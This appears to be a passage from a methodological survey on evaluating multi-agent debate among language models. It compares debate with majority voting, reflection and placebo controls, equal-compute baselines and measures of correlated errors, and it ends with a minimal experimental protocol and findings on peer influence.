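Choi and colleagues used the vote on round 0 to measure how much of a debate's success comes from having several answers to count. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 to 300 questions from each of seven datasets. Among these, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF asks which of two conversations is more helpful or less harmful. The agents debated on a full graph, on a sparse graph equivalent to a ring, or through a central agent that combined the others' responses and wrote the update in each round. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each debate had two revision rounds.

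| Task | One agent | Vote on round 0 | Full debate | Sparse debate | Centralised debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 43.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 73.0 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
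| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| **Average** | **72.05** | **76.91** | **73.77** | **73.30** | **65.51** |

Voting has the highest average. Full debate's average fell with more revision rounds, to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. But voting's lead over full debate at two rounds comes entirely from arithmetic. On the other six tasks, voting averages 73.2% and full debate 73.4%.

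The results for Llama-3.1-8B support voting more broadly. A single agent averaged 62.0%, and a vote on round 0 averaged 72.4%. After two rounds, full debate averaged 69.3%, sparse debate 69.9% and centralised debate 60.9%. Voting beat full debate on five of the seven tasks. Someone who compared full debate only with the single agent would attribute a 7-point gain to debate, but the same five agents gained 10 points by voting without any exchange.

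Small differences in these tables mean little. On formal logic, full debate with Qwen beats voting by two questions out of 126, but the same debate setting scores four questions lower in another table in the paper (52.4% instead of 55.6%).

Both columns of this comparison are votes, so it doesn't show how individual agents' accuracy changed. The next table compares the vote for full debate with Qwen with mean individual accuracy, using the single-agent averages as the starting values for individual accuracy. Mean individual accuracy fell sharply in arithmetic and GSM8K before the second revision round and was nearly flat in most tasks from that round on.

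| Task | Mean individual accuracy, round 0 → 2 | Majority vote, round 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% → 48.8% | 99.0% → 76.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% → 72.7% | 94.0% → 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% → 80.2% | 79.4% → 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% → 44.9% | 54.0% → 55.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% → 78.8% | 80.3% → 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% → 82.8% | 83.0% → 85.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% → 46.0% | 48.7% → 49.7% |

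On GSM8K, the agents' average accuracy fell by 14 points and the vote's accuracy by 5, so measuring only the vote would miss most of the decline. On formal logic and HH-RLHF, individual accuracy fell while the vote's accuracy rose slightly. On arithmetic, the gap between the vote and the average agent grew from 18 to 27 points. If the debate had mainly spread the same mistakes from agent to agent, this gap should have shrunk. Many of the new failures were therefore probably scattered wrong answers or responses with no readable answer, which do little harm to a vote as long as some agents still agree on the right answer.

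The method used to extract answers can change whether voting or debate scores higher. Choi and colleagues asked agents to end each response with the answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K, voting then scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they instead used the answer extraction from Du and colleagues' work, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Debate's apparent benefit with this extraction method may come from agents learning to write their answers in a form the program can read.

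The same explanation may apply to a test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. As a single agent, it scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, below the 7B model's 87.1%, which is unlikely to reflect its mathematical ability. Voting raised the score to 94.3%, and full debate with two revision rounds raised it to 94.0%. On HellaSwag, all three scores were between 86.2% and 86.7%. Choi and colleagues also ran three GPT-4 agents on four tasks. The vote's score after one, two or three revision rounds stayed within about 1.5 points of its score on round 0.

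With personas, whether debate beat voting depended on the task. On professional medicine, a team that included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% after two rounds of full debate, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, a team with personas such as a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and 80.3% after the same kind of debate. Each comparison used the same personas for voting and debate, so any improvement they made to the opening answers can't alone explain the differences.

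Choi and colleagues had no matching answers to count when agents summarized 30 news articles, so they reported the score of the best-performing agent in each round. That score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was 27.6 without debate and 26.9, 27.7 and 28.3 after one, two and three rounds. Picking the best agent after seeing the scores is also a kind of aggregation, since it uses the reference summary to choose among the agents. The best score can rise while the average summary gets worse, so these figures don't show whether the agents improved.

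### Scoring the last responses directly

*Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* doesn't aggregate the agents' answers in its debate experiments. It scores each question by the share of agents whose last response is correct. The paper doesn't argue for this rule, but it suits an experiment comparing how much agents gain from words alone and from words with state changes, because with a vote the score would also depend on how the answers were combined.

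The main experiments use two agents, so the choice of rule makes little difference. The accuracy of the vote and the mean individual accuracy are both 1 if both agents are right and 0 if both are wrong. If only one is right, the vote is a tie, and breaking it at random gives the right answer half the time, which matches the mean of 0.5. The two measures are therefore equal in expectation, as long as both responses contain a readable answer.

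Averaging accuracy across agents prevents team size from raising the score automatically. On formal logic with Qwen2.5-7B, debates with state changes scored 52.0%, 51.5%, 51.8% and 51.4% with two, three, four and five agents. Ordinary text debates scored 47.6%, 44.9%, 45.3% and 49.5%. Adding agents therefore gave the average agent little or no consistent help in either condition. Under majority voting, accuracy might have risen with team size simply because larger votes cancel more independent errors.

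The rule also makes losses visible. In two-agent text debates, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.6% on GSM8K, up from 87.9% for a single agent, but its accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.8% on abstract algebra and from 39.0% to 36.2% on college mathematics. The abstract algebra and college mathematics sets are small, so these declines could be due to chance, but there was no vote to cause or hide them.

For opinion questions, which have no right answer, a study can instead count how many agents end on the option they started with, as Qian did. This measures whether agents changed their answers, without counting agreement as success.

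### Writing tasks and the selection stage

In open-ended writing, two good responses rarely match, so a majority vote can't choose between them. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied four such tasks: proposing scientific ideas, writing argumentative essays, solving practical problems with unusual means, and general creative writing. Five copies of a model debated for two revision rounds, and then a judge using the same model selected one of the final responses.

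The researchers ran each prompt 15 times, because a good creative system should produce different texts when it tries again. They measured variety within groups of *G* = 5 selected texts. If *K* is the matrix of cosine similarities between the texts' embeddings and $\bar K = K/G$, the score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\!\big(-\operatorname{tr}(\bar K \log \bar K)\big).$$

It works like a count of effectively different texts. Five identical texts score 1 and five unrelated ones score 5. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22, because the second adds little.

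The most useful control applies the same judge to the round-0 responses, which separates the effect of selection from the effect of later rounds. The table averages the published results over the four tasks. A much larger model rated quality out of 100, and its preferences matched the majority of human annotators in 81% of comparisons.

| Model | Method | Quality | Variety between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
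| Qwen3-8B | One response | 69.8 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | Judge selects from round 0 | 71.2 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | Debate, then judge selects | 77.8 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | One response | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Judge selects from round 0 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Debate, then judge selects | 83.2 | 2.08 |

Selection alone raised quality by just over a point and hardly changed variety. The debate rounds raised quality by another four to seven points and reduced variety by a small amount, 3–4%. This suggests that the judge did not cause the loss of variety. The loss was largest for Gemma's scientific ideas, where variety fell from 2.66 to 2.44, and absent in Qwen's general creative writing.

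Nguyen and colleagues also found that variety among the five agents' texts, measured before the judge selected one, declined from round to round. They state that this decline necessarily makes the selected texts more alike between runs, but that doesn't follow for every way of revising. If agents copied random peers until all five texts matched, variety within the debate would disappear, but a different text could win in each run. The winners would vary as much as texts picked at random from round 0. Explaining the loss of variety between runs also requires showing that separate debates drift towards similar texts.

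A modified debate largely avoided the loss. Each agent was assigned a different way of thinking, such as logical or emotional, and saw only the two peer texts least like its own. Variety between runs was about a quarter higher than in ordinary debate, and quality was similar. The judge still discarded four of the five final texts, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest keeping a varied subset instead. A study of the exchange could rate all five, which would show whether debate improved the typical text or only gave the judge a better one to choose.

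### Reporting individual scores and votes together

Without aggregation, a debate produces no usable group answer. A person who asks a medical question needs one recommendation, not five separately scored responses. Individual scores also can't show whether a debate is worth using to make decisions. In the five-agent example where the number of right answers on two questions went from 5 and 1 to 3 and 3, the average individual score stayed the same, although the majority became right on both questions. In the example where it went from 3 and 0 to 2 and 2, the average individual score rose, although the group's decisions got worse.

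Mean individual accuracy can hide important differences in a mixed team. If a strong model falls from 90% to 80% while a weak one rises from 50% to 60%, the mean stays at 70%. A study whose agents have different models or roles should therefore report each agent's score as well as the mean.

The best compromise is to report individual scores and a majority vote at round 0 and after every revision round. The program can count the votes from saved answers after the debate, so this takes no extra model calls. The agents never see the result, so it can't influence what they write. A judge can work the same way with one extra call per round, provided that its prompt and model stay the same and it sees only that round's responses.

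Published studies often report part of this. Wynn and colleagues compare a vote on the initial responses with a vote after debate. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a pilot on 50 hard science questions and plots the accuracy of the majority answer and the share of unanimous answers in each round. Most of the increase in both came by the fourth round. The curves show when the group settled, but not how accurate the individual agents were or how many of the unanimous answers were wrong.

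The rule for ties has to be the same in every round. A fair rule gives credit of 1/*m* when the right answer is among *m* answers tied for the most votes, which is the average score under random tie-breaking. The rule should also state whether an unreadable response counts as an abstention in the vote, because it always counts as wrong in mean individual accuracy.

Leaving out aggregation removes only one confound. If mean individual accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, no vote or judge produced the gain. But the agents also had another attempt at the question and used more computation, so they might have improved just as much without reading one another's answers.

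## Separating the effect of exchange from second thoughts and extra computation

A second attempt draws a new random response and uses more computation, so an agent can change its answer without any input from its peers.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question independently each time and is right with probability 0.6. Its second answer differs from its first with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Half of these changes are corrections and half are subversions, so mean accuracy stays at 60%. A researcher who looked only at agents that started out wrong would see 60% of them correct themselves, and might attribute this to the debate. Real models behave less randomly, but in Hao and colleagues' experiment more than a third of disputed answers changed when agents saw no peers. A second attempt can also raise accuracy if the agent catches its own mistake.

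### Shared openings and the reflection control

The simplest precaution is to generate round 0 once and start every condition from the saved responses, as Li and colleagues did when they compared graphs. With three agents, 100 questions and 60% accuracy on each question, the difference in accuracy between two separately sampled sets of round 0 responses would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is larger than many reported effects of debate.

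The reflection control then repeats the revision rounds with the peers' responses left out, so each agent works from $B(x, z_i^{t-1}, \varnothing)$.

The number of calls, the agent's access to its own last response and the closing instruction all stay the same. If both conditions start from the same openings, the difference in mean individual accuracy after *T* rounds,

$$E = M_T^{\text{debate}} - M_T^{\text{reflection}},$$

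no longer includes the effect of simply answering again. It still includes the effect of having more text in the context, whatever that text contains.

*The Cost of Consensus* shows how much this control can change a conclusion. Teams of ten copies of a model answered, revised twice and then voted. In a third condition, the program replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

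| Task and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

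Debate seems to add 33 points to Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single attempt. Reflection adds 35, so the gain does not depend on the peers. Reflection scores higher than debate in all six rows, although neither difference for Llama is statistically significant.

### Filler and reasoning from other questions

Peers' messages make the context longer, and a small model may handle a long context badly even if every message is correct. Replacing the messages with neutral filler of the same length, as Qian did in one test, controls for length. Replacing them with reasoning from another question also controls for the effect of text that looks like a worked solution. If debate's results differ from those of both controls, the relevant content of the messages probably matters.

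On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 28 points lower with debate than with reflection. About 17 of those points were also lost when irrelevant text replaced the real messages, and the real messages accounted for another 11. This breakdown is approximate because the debate contexts were somewhat longer. The irrelevant text also isn't a perfectly neutral substitute, because unrelated reasoning can help an agent, for instance if it contains a useful arithmetic step or a clear format.

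### A vote with the same budget

The remaining control uses the same amount of computation as the debate to generate independent samples, then takes a majority vote. This tests whether the exchange improves accuracy more than independent sampling does with equal computation. It does not isolate how reading other agents' responses affects an individual agent, because voting itself raises accuracy.

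A fair vote needs more samples than the debate has calls if reading counts towards the budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives how many. Let a prompt have *c* tokens and a response *ℓ*, and let each agent read only its peers' latest responses in a revision round. With *N* agents and *T* revision rounds, the debate uses as many tokens as

$$k = N(T+1) + T\,N(N-1)\,\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

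independent samples. For three agents, one revision round, 200-token prompts and 400-token responses, *k* = 6 + 6 × 2/3 = 10. A six-call debate should therefore face a vote over ten samples. If agents also reread their own responses, the number rises to twelve.

The debate and the vote it is compared with often don't need to use exactly the same amount of computation. If a vote uses no more computation than the debate and is at least as accurate, the debate has no advantage over independent work at that budget. To demonstrate an advantage, the debate has to beat a vote that uses at least as much computation. A vote on the round 0 answers always uses less computation than the full debate, so a debate that loses to it has no advantage over independent work at the debate's budget. Debate lost to this vote on average in Choi and colleagues' comparison. If a debate beats the round 0 vote, a vote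 over more samples might still have done as well.

In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, debate did better than a vote but worse than a placebo in which agents read messages from other items. Five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw four shared criteria that favoured a decoy and two of six private criteria that favoured the right candidate. Over 200 items, debate scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 independent answers scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. The placebo scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing, and a single call that saw all the evidence scored 92.5%. In exploratory logs, real messages mostly kept agents on the decoy. An agent whose four peers all named the decoy moved away from it 4.4% of the time in real debate and 63.0% of the time when it read unrelated messages.

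### What Batra and colleagues measured

Batra and colleagues built their study around the reflection control. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions, with 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a target, which may be a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request. The other 700 can only be used to measure whether agents changed their position. Three copies of one model answered each question, then revised their answers over three rounds, reading both peers' responses each time. On a subset of 600 questions, the debates ran for twelve rounds. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

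The team allowed 2,048 tokens per response. The 512-token limit in Choi and colleagues' protocol would have cut off 28–50% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses before the final answer.

#### Answers settled before the reasoning

The researchers first tested when a changed answer becomes predictable. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed the reasoning it wrote after reading the round's message, and made it choose an option immediately. They then checked whether this choice matched the answer the agent eventually gave. The last column compares debate and reflection on questions where answers changed in both.

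| Model | Match after debate | Match after reflection | Mean difference on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 40.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 15.6 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 35.9 points |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes during debate, the model already preferred the new answer before the agent had written anything. The reasoning in the transcript therefore often elaborates a choice the agent had already made after reading its peers' responses. Looking only at changed answers could miss agents that first leaned towards a peer's answer and then reasoned their way back, but such cases seem rare, because agents that kept their answer chose it immediately 97–99% of the time in both conditions.

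Two further controls on Qwen replaced the reader's own reasoning instead of the peers' messages. With neutral filler, the match rates were 62.9% after debate and 15.6% after reflection, so the delay before the answer made little difference. With reasoning about another question, the rates were 52.6% and 48.0%. Batra and colleagues conclude that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect. However, the gap narrowed mainly because the rate after reflection more than doubled. Irrelevant reasoning may have made the agents less likely to keep their previous answers, which makes this control harder to interpret than the filler.

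#### Answer, reasoning and source

To find out which part of a message had influence, the researchers measured

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X),$$

where *X* is the agent's previous answer and *Y* is a disagreeing peer's. Compared with no peer messages, bare answers raised *m* by 0.59 for Qwen, reasoning without the final answer line raised it by 1.31, and complete messages raised it by 1.95. These changes multiply the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the two separate effects in Qwen and 60% in Gemma.

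The reasoning may still have revealed the answer, since the program removed only the last line. Zhao and colleagues' test is less prone to this problem because it removed every stated answer. *What Do Agents Communicate?* used a related method on five multi-agent systems, masking one kind of content at a time, and found that removing reasoning or verification significantly lowered performance.

The model also favoured a peer's text more when it was labelled as the agent's own previous response, by 0.75 to 1.30 on the same scale. Moving the text to another position changed *m* by at most 0.03. This preference is the opposite of the deference that Choi and colleagues mostly found in older models, so neither should be assumed for a new model.

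In another test, the prompt described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Track record mattered more than status in all three models. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description, by 0.20 for Qwen, 0.99 for Llama and 0.97 for Gemma.

The researchers also blocked the models' attention, the mechanism through which later tokens draw on earlier ones, from reaching the disagreeing messages. This removed all of the measured effect in Llama and Gemma and 80% of it in Qwen, which has other layers that carry information forward.

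#### Small gains and more shared errors

For group results, Batra and colleagues kept only questions with a target, a fixed set of options and readable answers from every agent. Including unreadable opening answers would have inflated debate's gain to about three points.

| Model | Vote on round 0 | Vote after debate | Unanimously wrong, reflection | Unanimously wrong, debate | Increase in unanimous errors |
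|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% | 89.2% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 7.4 points |

Debate raised Gemma's accuracy by 1.2 points over the opening vote, but its rate of unanimous errors was 3.6 points higher than with reflection. Llama's gain over the opening vote is too small to distinguish from zero. Debate was clearly more accurate than the vote after reflection only for Llama, whose agents got worse when they revised alone.

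The paper calls the opening vote compute-matched, but the vote uses three responses and the debate uses twelve. A gain of about one point therefore does not show that debate beats a vote over twelve responses. The increase in unanimous errors is better supported, because reflection uses the same number of calls as debate. When the opening majority was wrong, all three agents ended up agreeing on that wrong answer in 76% of debates for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

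### Measures of change and dependence

Evaluating a debate without aggregation requires counting how each agent's answers changed. Suppose three agents each answer 100 questions, and 180 of their 300 initial answers are right. Both conditions start from these answers.

| Change from round 0 to round *T* | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 162 | 165 |
| Right to wrong (subversion) | 18 | 15 |
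| Wrong to right (correction) | 42 | 30 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong, same wrong answer | 58 | 65 |

Accuracy rises by (42 − 18)/300 = 8 percentage points in debate and by (30 − 15)/300 = 5 in reflection, so the exchange effect *E* is 3 percentage points. Switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change accuracy, but it can still be a sign of influence, especially if the new answer is a peer's.

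Raw counts depend on how many answers started out right. The correction rate in debate is 42/120 = 35%, and the subversion rate is 18/180 = 10%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if a correction rate *γ* and a subversion rate *σ* stayed the same in every round, mean accuracy would move towards

$$p^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \sigma}.$$

Here *p*\* is 0.35/0.45 = 78%. The same rates would lower the accuracy of a team that starts at 90%, even though its agents are more likely to correct an error than to abandon a right answer. Real rates vary with the number of peers who are right, so *p*\* is better for describing one round than for forecasting many.

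The agreement rate is the share of questions on which all agents give the same answer, and the unanimous error rate is the share on which they all give the same wrong one. A study needs both rates because agreement can rise because agents make the same mistakes, as it did under Shen and colleagues' influence scores.

Batra and colleagues measure how far agents succeed and fail together by estimating the correlation *ρ* between agents' correctness. They convert *ρ* into an effective number of independent voters, *n*<sub>eff</sub> = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), using the expression from Liu and colleagues' bound on voting error.

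*ρ* can be estimated from answers scored 1 or 0. Let *B* be *N* times the sample variance of the questions' average scores, and let *W* be the average sample variance within a question. The estimate of *ρ* is then (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + (*N* − 1)*W*).

For example, suppose three agents answer ten questions. All three are right on five questions, all three are wrong on three, and exactly two agents are right on each of the remaining questions. Then *B* ≈ 0.626, *W* ≈ 0.067 and *ρ* ≈ 0.74, so *n*<sub>eff</sub> = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.74) ≈ 1.2.

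After three rounds on all questions with targets, *n*<sub>eff</sub> was 1.07 for every model under debate and between 1.27 and 1.62 under reflection. Even the reflection values are well below three, partly because copies of a model find the same questions hard. On questions that began with disagreement, *n*<sub>eff</sub> ended at 1.02–1.07 in the twelve-round debates, compared with 1.70–2.10 under reflection.

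A low *n*<sub>eff</sub> isn't harmful in itself. It means that the third matching answer adds little evidence, but it doesn't measure whether that answer is right. If every debate ends in unanimity, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 1 whether the agents are right on 60% of questions or 90%.

### Where equal-budget comparisons disagree

Soon after debate was introduced, researchers began to question whether its benefits justified the extra computation. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency. Some systems did better after tuning, and adjusting how readily agents agreed could make debate outperform every alternative tested. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies by the number of queries and tokens they used.

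*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, at about six calls per question. Debate mostly lost to both a single chain of reasoning and self-consistency. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed the published tables and found debate ahead of self-consistency in only 19% of these comparisons. Across the five audited studies that reported both baselines, 53 of debate's 123 apparent wins over a single attempt disappeared when debate was compared with a sampled baseline. Six of the nine studies in the full audit set out to test debate sceptically, so these figures do not represent the whole literature.

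*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study ran Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and varied the number of samples, agents and rounds. Self-consistency reached at most 68.7% accuracy, while the best debate setup, with four agents and two rounds, reached 70.0% using comparable compute. A mixture-of-agents system, in which successive layers of models combine the previous layer's responses, reached 71.4%.

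Part of the disagreement comes from how computation is measured. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. A processor can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one by one, so with their formulas and hardware values, writing one token takes about as long as reading 12.5. The six-call debate that matched ten samples in tokens would match only about 6.5 samples in estimated time. The same debate answers can therefore beat sampling when the two methods are given equal time, yet lose to it when they are given equal tokens.

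Chance could explain much of the rest. Debate leads self-consistency by 1.3 points (13 questions in 1,000), but each accuracy has a margin of about ±3 points, and the best settings were chosen on the same questions used for scoring. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on 250 MMLU-Pro questions, debate scored 1.5 points below self-consistency at matched token use. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, which includes a 1.3-point lead for debate.

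The extra tokens needed to read other agents' answers can't explain every null result. Ferreira and colleagues compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine samples, which used the same number of calls and nearly the same number of written tokens. Debate beat a single agent by 6.6 points on MMLU and 3.3 on GSM8K, but it had no advantage over the nine-sample vote, even though debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

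In *Think More or Read More?*, self-consistency equaled or beat debate in 93% of 980 matched settings, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. The gap was widest under tight budgets and nearly vanished under a loose one. A near-zero average can also hide large differences between questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate, made up of many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

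The case for debate is stronger when agents have different knowledge. Copies of a model with the same prompt have no private evidence to share, so exchange can only help them use what they already have. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested pairs of different models on finding errors in other models' responses. Across the six models tested, always siding with whichever member of a pair was right would have removed 18–77% of the better member's errors. Their protocol asks debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, and a judge gives the verdict. It beat single agents with self-consistency at the same token budget. This result supports one particular protocol with a judge, and doesn't show whether the debaters themselves became more accurate.

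### Why intervals must be computed over questions

When three agents answer the same 100 questions, their 300 answers are not independent. If the correctness of any two agents' answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.9, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.9) ≈ 107 independent ones. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is then 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 if every answer is treated as independent. Debate raises the correlation, so assuming independence understates the standard error most in the debate condition, which is the one of most interest.

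A bootstrap over questions avoids this. It draws as many questions as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keeps every agent's answers from every condition for each question drawn. It then recalculates the difference between debate and reflection. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences gives the interval. Batra and colleagues use 2,000 repetitions. Their benchmark has 610 questions built from 156 base items, with several variants of some scenarios, and variants of the same scenario should also stay together in the resampling.

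Most rows in *The Cost of Consensus* use 100 questions with three runs each, but the published margins of error, about ±5.6 points, match those calculated for 300 separate questions. For 100 questions run once, the margin would be up to ±9.8 points. Averaging three runs reduces the randomness of generation but doesn't add new questions, so the appropriate margin is between the two.

### A minimal protocol

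A small study can use three copies of one model, one revision round and 500 questions with known answers. With the response lengths assumed above, the steps below take 19 calls per question, or 9,500 in total.

1. Fix the model, temperature, prompts, answer format, token limit and main measure before looking at any results. Use the same neutral prompt for all agents.
2. Generate round 0 once and save all three responses to each question.
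3. Run the debate from these responses. Every agent reads both peers in full, and all agents revise simultaneously.
4. Run the reflection control from the same responses, with the same closing instruction and the agent's own response but no peer text.
5. Run a placebo from the same responses, replacing each peer message with one of similar length about another question in the same subject.
6. Draw seven more independent samples per question. Together with round 0, they give a ten-sample vote that uses about as many tokens as the debate. Record calls, tokens read and tokens written for every condition.
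7. Score each agent separately. Report *E* as the main result, along with corrections, subversions, wrong-to-wrong changes, unreadable answers, agreement, unanimous errors and *n*<sub>eff</sub> for every condition. Count votes afterwards from the saved answers.
8. Repeat the analysis on the questions that began with disagreement. Select them from round 0, so that every condition has the same set.
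9. Bootstrap over questions and give an interval for each difference: debate minus reflection, debate minus placebo, and the debate's vote minus the ten-sample vote.

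## Recognising and repairing an exchange that makes answers worse

When debate scores below its controls, the saved transcripts can help explain why. An agent may give up a right answer because its peers disagree, or the whole team may settle early on an error that most of its members share. Agents may also restate their answers without addressing each other's arguments, or overlook a fact that only one of them had.

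### Losses in mixed teams

Wynn and colleagues asked whether debate still helps when agents differ in ability. They formed all ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three tests, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K. The table compares the accuracy of the majority vote in round 0 with its accuracy after two revision rounds, as percentages averaged over five runs.

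| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
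| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered the vote's accuracy for all ten teams on CommonsenseQA, for seven on MMLU and for four on GSM8K. Some of the CommonsenseQA losses are only about a point, with standard errors of up to four points, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single team's result. But the teams share three models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would give.

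A majority of stronger models did not stop a team from losing accuracy. Two Llamas with one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points on every test and ended below the accuracy of a Llama working alone (57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%). Two GPTs with one Mistral also lost on every test, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. By contrast, one GPT with two Llamas gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K.

The rule for ties affects some of these comparisons. One GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debating, although a single Mistral scores 34.2%. A majority for the right answer needs at least one Mistral to be right, which can happen on at most about 68% of questions. Many three-way ties must therefore have been resolved in favour of GPT's answer.

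### Giving up a right answer

In a transcript of this failure, an agent with a sound solution adopts its peers' answer without identifying any mistake in its own work. Researchers can detect this from the subversion rate, especially if they split the rate by how many peers shared the agent's answer and compare it with the reflection control. Wynn and colleagues found that subversions outnumbered corrections, and that agents abandoned right answers most often when no peer agreed with them. They ran no reflection control, so some of these agents might have changed their answers anyway.

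Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) report in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* that whether an agent adopts a peer's answer depends mostly on the agent itself. They tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on three two-option tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, answering yes-or-no common-sense questions, and detecting sarcasm. Two models first labelled a text independently and explained their choice. If they disagreed, one read the other's label and explanation and chose again.

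The researchers ran each step ten times per text to measure shifts in probability. If a model working alone calls a text sarcastic in two of ten runs, then does so in nine of ten after a peer argues for sarcasm, the shift is 0.7. The average of these shifts, adjusted for how far each model could move, is an influence score between 0 and 1. A model's susceptibility is its average score as the listener, and its persuasiveness is its average score as the speaker.

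Most scores exceeded 0.5. Susceptibility varied about twice as much as persuasiveness, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10. Gemma-27B was the most susceptible model on every task, at 0.78 to 0.89, although it had given the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts. An agent's consistency in isolation is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer in an exchange. Size was also a poor guide, since small Gemma and Llama models influenced larger models in the same family at least as much as the reverse.

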